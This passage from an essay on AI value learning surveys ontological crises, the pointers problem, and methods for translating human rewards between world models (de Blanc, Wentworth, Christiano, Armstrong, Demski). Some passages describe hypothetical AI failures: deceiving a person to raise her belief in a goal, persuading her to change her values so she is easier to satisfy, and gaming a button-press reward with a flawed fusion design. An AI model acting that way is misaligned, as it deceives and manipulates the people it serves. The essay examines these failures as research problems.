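Even here, the answer may not be what the programmer wanted. De Blanc grants that the agent might conceivably stand one cell short of the end, since the corridor is longer than expected. Suppose the programmer chose the right end because a lamp hangs three steps from the left end and she wants the robot under it. The robot should then stand in cell 4, but the method sends it to cell 5 because neither model includes the lamp.

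De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The two maps for the corridor require 40 probabilities, but maps between models with 1,000 and 2,000 states would require four million, and the search would probably have many more local optima. He also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions never change, and leaves open how to handle continuous models or models whose time steps differ in length.

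Early readers also raised doubts in an online discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought it premature to look for a specific algorithm while the choice of ontology raised so many philosophical problems. Another asked why the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when the two distributions are swapped. The order matters because the method treats each model's own matrices as the truth. The penalty is therefore infinite for ruling out something that happens, but finite for giving some probability to something that never happens.

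### Two maps that fit equally well

A more basic problem arises when the corridor is symmetric. Suppose it has only two cells, left and right, and the agent can either stay or cross to the other cell. Its sensor gives the same reading in both. The goal is to be in the right cell. The agent then learns a new model from experience, also with two states, which it labels P and Q. In both models the matrices are

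T(stay) = [1 0; 0 1], T(cross) = [0 1; 1 0], A = [1 1],

with a semicolon between rows. One possible map sends P to left and Q to right. Another sends P to right and Q to left. Each model then simulates the other perfectly under either map, so the total divergence is 0 both times.

| New state | Utility under the first map | Utility under the second map |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 |

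An agent in P that uses the first map will cross, and one that uses the second will stay. Hill-climbing would settle on one of the maps by chance. More data about the corridor would not help, since both maps already predict everything the agent can observe. An agent that averaged the two maps' utilities would be indifferent between the cells.

The agent's belief about its current state may show which map is correct. If it was sure that it was in the left cell just before it changed models, and the new model places it in P, then P must be left. De Blanc's criterion compares only the models' matrices and doesn't include this belief. Adding it would rule out the second map, but only if the agent still knew where it was.

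The post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* responds to de Blanc by defining rewards that need no translation. It defines a state as the probabilities of all the agent's future observations, for every way the agent might act. A reward on such states has a value in every model that makes predictions about the same actions and observations. The post proves that for each such reward, the agent can run an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of it. It leaves open how to extend a reward written for a single model, and suggests that de Blanc's map would probably not produce a reward of the required kind.

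By this definition, the left and right cells are the same state because no experiment by the agent can tell them apart, so the reward must be equal in both. The post compares a reward that violates this rule to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition has no observable effect. This objection is reasonable when the strange goal is the agent's own, but the goal may come from a person who can see more than the robot can. If she wants the robot in the right cell because a visitor will come to the door there, her goal makes sense, and the robot's sensor is too poor to represent it.

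### Symmetry in imitation learning

*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem in simulated robots. It trains one robot to imitate another with a different body, so the two share neither states nor actions. The method uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within one space to the distances within the other. It matches the expert's state-action pairs to the learner's so that pairs far apart for the expert are also far apart for the learner.

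The method recovers the right behaviour only up to an isometry, a transformation that preserves all these distances, such as a reflection. In a mirrored maze this did no harm, and the learner reached the goal from a single demonstration. But a two-legged walker imitating a running cheetah ran forwards or backwards depending on the random seed. Fickinger and colleagues point out that running the method with several seeds will produce the right behaviour. Someone still has to recognise it, however, which requires knowledge of the goal that the method lacks.

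A few known correspondences can break such a symmetry. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant of optimal transport that uses pairs of points already known to match. In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019) use shared tasks instead. They look for a map that preserves the dynamics and sends only optimal actions to optimal actions. Many maps may do this for one task, but fewer will do it for several. In the two-cell corridor, demonstrations of fetching a parcel from the right-hand cell, given in both models, would rule out the wrong map, and the agent could then use the correct one to translate other goals. The method needs demonstrations in both models, but they don't have to be paired step by step.

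### Maps between causal models

*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem close to de Blanc's. A structural causal model describes how each variable depends on others, so it can predict the effects of an intervention. One laboratory might model smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, while another models only smoking and cancer. The method learns stochastic matrices that translate values of the detailed model's variables into values of the simpler one's. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating first and then intervening in the simpler model.

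The researchers measure the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is symmetric and always finite. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) shows that when maps are chained, the total error measured this way is bounded by the errors of the separate maps, so an agent that changes its model several times can bound its total error from the error of each change.

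Zennaro and colleagues used their method to combine data from two groups that make battery electrodes. Filling a gap in one group's data with translated measurements from the other reduced the mean squared error of predictions from 1.86 to 0.22. But people had to specify which variables correspond, and the search can end in a local optimum. A better fit also doesn't guarantee a better translation. In one small test where the researchers knew the best map, dropping the requirement that every value in the simpler model have a counterpart improved the fit slightly, from 0.72 to 0.68, but moved the learned map further from the best one, from a distance of 3 to 5.

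Stuart Armstrong's generalised models replace the map with a relation, so a state in either model can correspond to several states in the other. According to *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, by a category theorist, the rules for which relations are allowed are not settled enough to support deeper results.

### When a translation must exist

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts have counterparts in another agent's model, whatever that model looks like. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different latent variables, which neither agent observes directly. The two observations must be independent once either agent's latent variable is known. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when each observation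 alone determines Alice's variable.

Bob's variable must capture everything the two observations have in common. If Alice can determine her variable from either observation alone, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's variable must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use either observation as his latent variable. For Alice's variable to be a function of his in both cases, each observation must determine it. The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately.

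Suppose an agent in the long corridor stands still and reads its sensor twice. Either reading determines whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and given that fact the readings are independent. Any model that meets the theorem's conditions must therefore contain enough information to determine whether the agent is at the right end. The model need not specify which inner cell the agent is in, because neither reading determines that. In the two-cell corridor the readings reveal nothing, so the theorem gives no guarantee for "right". The theorem also doesn't identify which of Alice's variables she values.

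### When the old model belongs to a person

De Blanc's agent has its old model in memory and a utility for every state in it. An assistant translating a person's reward has neither her model nor her utilities. It also can't assume that its sensors and actions are the same as hers, since she has eyes and hands and it may have a laser scanner and wheels. It would have to learn which of her observations and actions correspond to its own before it could apply the criterion.

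Behaviour can reveal an agent's model under some conditions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent whose utility is known and whose choices stay close to optimal after every change to how parts of its environment work. Those choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. But in inverse reinforcement learning the learner is still trying to find the utility, and people rarely stay that close to optimal when their surroundings change.

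Suppose a robot with an accurate five-cell model watches a woman in the dark corridor. She starts at the left end, takes three steps to the right and stops in cell 4. She may believe that the corridor has four cells and want to be at the right end, in which case the robot should translate her goal to cell 5. Or she may know that it has five cells and want to be in cell 4. Her steps are the same either way, as with Alice's trips to the fast-food restaurant, so even with a perfect method for translating between models, the robot can't work out from her steps which model to translate from.

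## Rewards over things the agent's model does not contain

In the dark corridor, the robot could have translated the woman's goal if it had known which model she was using. Sometimes even knowing both models isn't enough, because what a person cares about has no counterpart in the robot's model and perhaps none in the world. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. It isn't clear what an AI should do for her if there are no ghosts.

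### Utility over latent variables

Wentworth models the human as an ideal Bayesian agent. Her world model is a network of variables X, linked by cause and effect, and she chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(A = a)].

Here u is her utility function, and do(A = a) means that she works out the consequences of taking action a. Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning that she infers them from what she observes, and they include most of what she values. For example, her eyes register light, from which she infers trees, cars and other people's moods.

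She never has to compute u in full. If u is a sum with one term for each variable and her action affects only the third variable, she can compare her options using the third term alone. She can therefore value the happiness of people she will never meet, but her choices won't reveal how much.

Suppose a woman puts a bowl of rice on an altar every evening for her grandmother's ghost. She values the ghost's happiness at 10 and the effort at −1. She believes the ghost is happy with probability 0.9 if there is rice and 0.2 if there isn't, so an evening with rice is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and an evening without it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. A robot watching her records the rice and the altar but has no variable for the ghost.

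The robot can still explain everything she does with a reward of 8 for rice and 2 for an empty altar. This works in general because averaging u over the latent variables gives a utility function on observations and actions that produces the same behaviour. But the new function incorporates her beliefs, as the value of a tidy kitchen did. If a priest tells her that the ghost now prefers tea, she will switch to tea, and the robot has to conclude that her tastes have changed, although she values the ghost's happiness exactly as before.

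### A choice between two models

An AI helping the woman has to plan with some model, and Wentworth argues that neither her model nor the AI's own works. Suppose her grandson falls ill. In her model, he recovers with probability 0.9 if the ghost is happy and 0.5 if it isn't, and medicine makes no difference. In the AI's more accurate model, antibiotics raise his chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.95 and rice has no effect.

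If the AI plans with her model, it can compute u, because that model has a variable for the ghost. It will then put out rice instead of giving antibiotics, and the boy's chance of recovery will stay at 0.5. If the AI plans with its own model, it can predict that antibiotics will help, but it can't compute u, because u also depends on the probability that the ghost is happy and its model has no variable for the ghost.

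Learning her reward function on the AI's states is therefore undefined until someone specifies which function of the AI's variables, if any, corresponds to the ghost. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because people's latent variables seem to them to point to real things. He compares learning a reward without this correspondence to imitating a text-search program without access to text.

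An assistance game doesn't avoid the problem, because no θ can refer to a ghost that the game's states leave out. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more broadly that an AI in such a game is uncertain which utility function a person has but assumes she has one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends assistance games, but lists as an open issue how an agent should update its beliefs when the definition of the state of the world can change.

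### Why a better AI model is not enough

Steinhardt had already warned that a person's values are a latent variable in the AI's model, so faults in that model can distort the values the AI infers. Designers can reduce such faults by improving the model. Wentworth considers the ghost problem more severe because the inputs to a person's values are latent variables in that person's own model, which the designers can't choose. A perfect model of the world would have no ghost in it, and including one would make the model's predictions bad.

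Even a perfect model of the world, including the woman's brain, would give the AI only her estimate of the ghost's happiness. The AI could predict everything she would say about the ghost, but raising her estimate would be like training the robot hand to look as if it had grasped the ball.

The same difficulty arises when people ask an AI questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies how to get an AI to report what it knows, and assumes that the developers and the AI agree on the variables. It acknowledges that without this assumption, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be when a variable maps to nothing in the AI's model. For example, if someone asks "Is my grandmother at peace?", the AI's model might contain nothing that corresponds to being at peace.

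### Two sets of states and one set of observations

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the mismatch without assuming a utility function. The human's world model is W = (S, P, Ω, O), where S is a set of possible histories of the world, P gives their probabilities, Ω is a set of observations such as videos, and O gives the observation that each history would produce. The AI's model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), so the two share only Ω. To tell the human how many trees are in the garden, the AI should infer a history in S′ from its observations, translate it with a map c from S′ to S, and answer in the human's terms.

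There is also an indirect map, which predicts what she would observe and then works out what she would infer from it:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

Christiano worries that an AI may learn the indirect map c\* instead of c, because c\* needs only the two world models, whereas c could be complicated. The indirect map goes wrong when the observations are misleading.

The ghost is a problem for both maps. Suppose the woman takes creaking floorboards as a sign that the ghost is restless, while in the AI's model they creak because the air is dry. The indirect map gives every history in S′ a probability that the ghost is happy, and an AI that maximised this probability would buy a humidifier to stop the creaking. The direct map c has to send each history in S′ to one in S. If every history in S contains a ghost that is either happy or unhappy, nothing in S′ determines which to choose. If S also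 includes histories without ghosts, c can send every history in S′ to one of these, but the AI then needs to know how the woman values them.

Christiano is more optimistic about the opposite case, where the AI's model contains something that the person's lacks. He argues that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people do understand, as bacteria did for the surgeon. That argument doesn't help when the extra thing is in the person's model.

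### Preferences in many partial models

Stuart Armstrong starts from a different picture of the human. He proposes that people have many partial models, each covering a small part of life, and that their preferences exist within these. A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or being poor. A person has no complete reward function for an AI to discover, so the AI has to construct one. In outline, it would:

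1. collect her partial preferences and their strengths, partly by asking short hypothetical questions that don't put her in an unusual frame of mind;
2. work out what the symbols in each partial model refer to, by checking which features of the world they predict;
3. extend each preference to situations it didn't cover, put the preferences on a common scale and add them up;
4. adjust the weights according to her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

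This changes how an AI should treat her answers. Suppose it asks what she really wants, and she says "money" and confirms it when asked if she is sure. An AI that assumes she knows her reward function will maximise her money, while one that assumes she is answering from a partial model will ask about cases where she has money without the things that usually come with it, such as being rich with nothing to buy while everyone despises her.

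Some concepts break down outside familiar situations. Armstrong's example is a preference for "natural" products, where he suggests extending the usual connotations of "natural", such as "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting". For the ghost, the connotations might be respect for the grandmother and the family's habit of gathering at the altar. He would remove preferences that rest on false beliefs or make them conditional on those beliefs being true. If made conditional, the woman's preference would become "if there are ghosts, make them happy", which has no effect on the plans of an AI that is certain there are none.

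*Full toy model for preference learning* applies Armstrong's procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences. Working through the example suggested to him that there may be a cleaner way to combine them. When he published the procedure, one reader objected that someone may value positive conscious experiences without being able to tell which physical systems have them, and doubted that standard machine learning could extend such a preference. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't, and replied that this difficulty belongs to the second step. His proposal therefore still needs a way to find referents, though it relies less on any single one.

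### Dropping the term

When a reward refers to something the agent's model does not contain, the simplest response is to delete that thing from the reward. If the utility function is a sum, this amounts to treating the ghost's happiness as constant. Putting out rice then contributes only −1, for the effort, so the AI stops doing it.

How much this loses depends on why she values the ghost's happiness. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people value many things because they expect them to lead to others. He writes the value of an outcome o as

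V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is its intrinsic value and Impact(o, x) is the difference it makes to the expected value of another outcome x. Suppose the woman values her grandson's recovery at 20. In her model, a happy ghost raises its probability by 0.4, which is worth 8. If she values the ghost's happiness at 10 in all, only 2 of this is for the ghost's own sake. An AI that knows this can delete the ghost and still pursue the recovery with antibiotics, which add 0.45 × 20 = 9 in its own model.

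De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL misses this structure because it infers how much people value outcomes but not why. He leaves open whether an AI should serve what a person wants or what she would want if her beliefs were more accurate. His example is a smoker who believes that smoking hardly affects his health and would not smoke if he believed otherwise.

Deletion can do far more damage. Demski (2021), in a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*, imagines someone whose whole community tries to keep its ancestors' ghosts happy. Her reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives all refer to the ghosts. An AI that deleted everything she justified by the ghosts would leave her with little beyond pleasures such as beauty and dancing.

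Deletion also fails when one concept turns out to cover several things. Demski gives the example of depression, which people talk about as a single condition, although many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might model those problems in detail but have no variable for depression. If it deleted the depression term from its reward, it would ignore real suffering.

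### Using the nearest counterpart

The nearest counterpart to depression is some combination of the separate problems. Suppose a woman wants to relieve her brother's depression, and the AI's model contains only bad sleep and low mood, each scored from 0 to 10, with lower scores being better. Both scores are now 8, and two treatments are available.

| Treatment | Bad sleep | Low mood | Average with equal weights | Average if mood counts for 70% |
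|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The AI should choose A if sleep and mood count equally, and B if mood counts for 70%. If sleep and mood had always risen and fallen together in the people she knew, she would never have had to decide how much each one mattered, and her past choices would fit any weights.

The ghost has several possible counterparts, including the rice, the wishes the grandmother expressed when she was alive, and the woman's belief that the ghost is happy. Using the woman's belief would give the AI a reason to deceive her. Demski warns of the same failure with depression, where an AI might adopt the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured.

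One reader of Wentworth's post suggested that the AI should do whatever would make ghosts happy if they were real, going by the person's beliefs about what ghosts like. If the AI applies this rule only to the 2 points that the woman assigns to the ghost for its own sake, rice is worth 0.7 × 2 − 1 = 0.4, so the AI should fetch the antibiotics and also put out the rice. But the AI would then be using her model for one term, and she might not want the rice if she knew there was no ghost.

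De Blanc's method would return the map with the lowest divergence even if that map was poor. Demski would prefer that the AI fail gracefully when there is no good translation. In the discussion of Demski's post, Wentworth said he expected that a general method exists that would report an error in such cases, though he saw no obviously correct way to handle the errors. Some evidence suggests that these errors would be uncommon. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have already picked out most of the things a word might refer to.

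### Letting the person's own views decide

Demski proposes that the AI should maximise a person's values using models that she believes accurately track what she cares about. The woman doesn't need to understand the AI's model of depression. In her own model, her brother has a true level of depression, which she and the AI each estimate. She may believe the AI's estimate tracks the true level better than hers does, just as she might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression. The AI should not aim to make its estimate agree with hers, because it could do that by fooling her.

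This gives a reasonable way to choose between the two treatments. She can leave the weights to the AI if she trusts its understanding of depression, or tell it that her brother's mood matters more to her.

The ghost case is harder, because she may trust the AI about antibiotics but not about ghosts. Demski describes three ways she might react even if the evidence convinced her. She could drop only the ghost explanation and keep her other values, discard every value she had explained by ghosts, or keep only those she would have come to hold anyway. She might not trust her first reaction and might want help thinking it through. In the meantime, the AI could keep putting out rice, since this takes little effort and she can stop it at any time.

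Demski also argued in the discussion that the AI should start from the person's prior beliefs as well as her values. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't, it may make plans she distrusts even if it has her utility function right. An AI that started from her prior would still accept any evidence that she would accept. Others had objected to an earlier version of this idea, and Demski acknowledged that people's actual beliefs are often irrational. He therefore wants the AI to use the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which is harder to learn than the beliefs they act on.

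A review published with Wentworth's post shows how a reward could remain defined after such changes of belief. It treats the person as a learner who considers many hypotheses about the world. Her reward r is defined on a fixed basic set of states, and each hypothesis has its own detailed states and a map ι from these to the basic set. The reward of a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)), the same formula as for lifting a reward. Her reward has a value in a world without ghosts if the basic set includes "there are no ghosts"; otherwise, she can't consider that hypothesis.

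An AI that follows a person's views may also have an incentive to change them. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. The AI might persuade the woman to stop believing in ghosts only because she would then be easier to satisfy. It could instead serve her values as they are at each moment, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. But its goals would then be as inconsistent over time as hers.

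### Objections from readers

Several readers thought the ghost example was harmless because if there are no ghosts, nobody has to make them happy. Demski agrees that there is no serious problem if a person's beliefs already determine how she would value a world without ghosts and the AI can infer this. His more elaborate example is meant for people who wouldn't know what to value in such a world, or wouldn't trust their own reaction.

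Another reader argued that an AI pursuing imaginary goals would only waste some time and energy, as people do. This is true of leaving a ghost a bowl of rice each night, but not of planning a sick child's treatment around one. A third reader pointed out that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would still protect her family. That seems right for most people with an isolated superstition.

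Demski's wider concern is that an accurate AI might not use concepts for the things people value, because very few of those things are basic objects in physics. One reader replied that people can want more tables or happiness even though neither is basic, and that the AI should take people's concepts and adjust them in ways those people would endorse. Demski agreed, and said the problem lay with AI designs that don't do this.

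Another objection came from a reader who observed that language models already understand what someone means by "pass the butter", although no one has solved the pointers problem. Wentworth had answered an earlier form of this argument by distinguishing an AI that understands a request from one that acts on it. Suppose an AI learns to maximise how often a person presses a button, and she promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may understand exactly what she wants and still give her a design with flaws that she will notice only after pressing the button. Designers would have to find what inside the AI represents her meaning and train the AI to pursue that.

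Language models weaken the claim that an AI's model may lack human concepts, since these models learn from what people write. A language model can describe what ghosts are supposed to like and could probably predict that the woman would switch from rice to tea. But this knowledge doesn't determine whether her grandmother's ghost is happy, or what she should value if there is no ghost.
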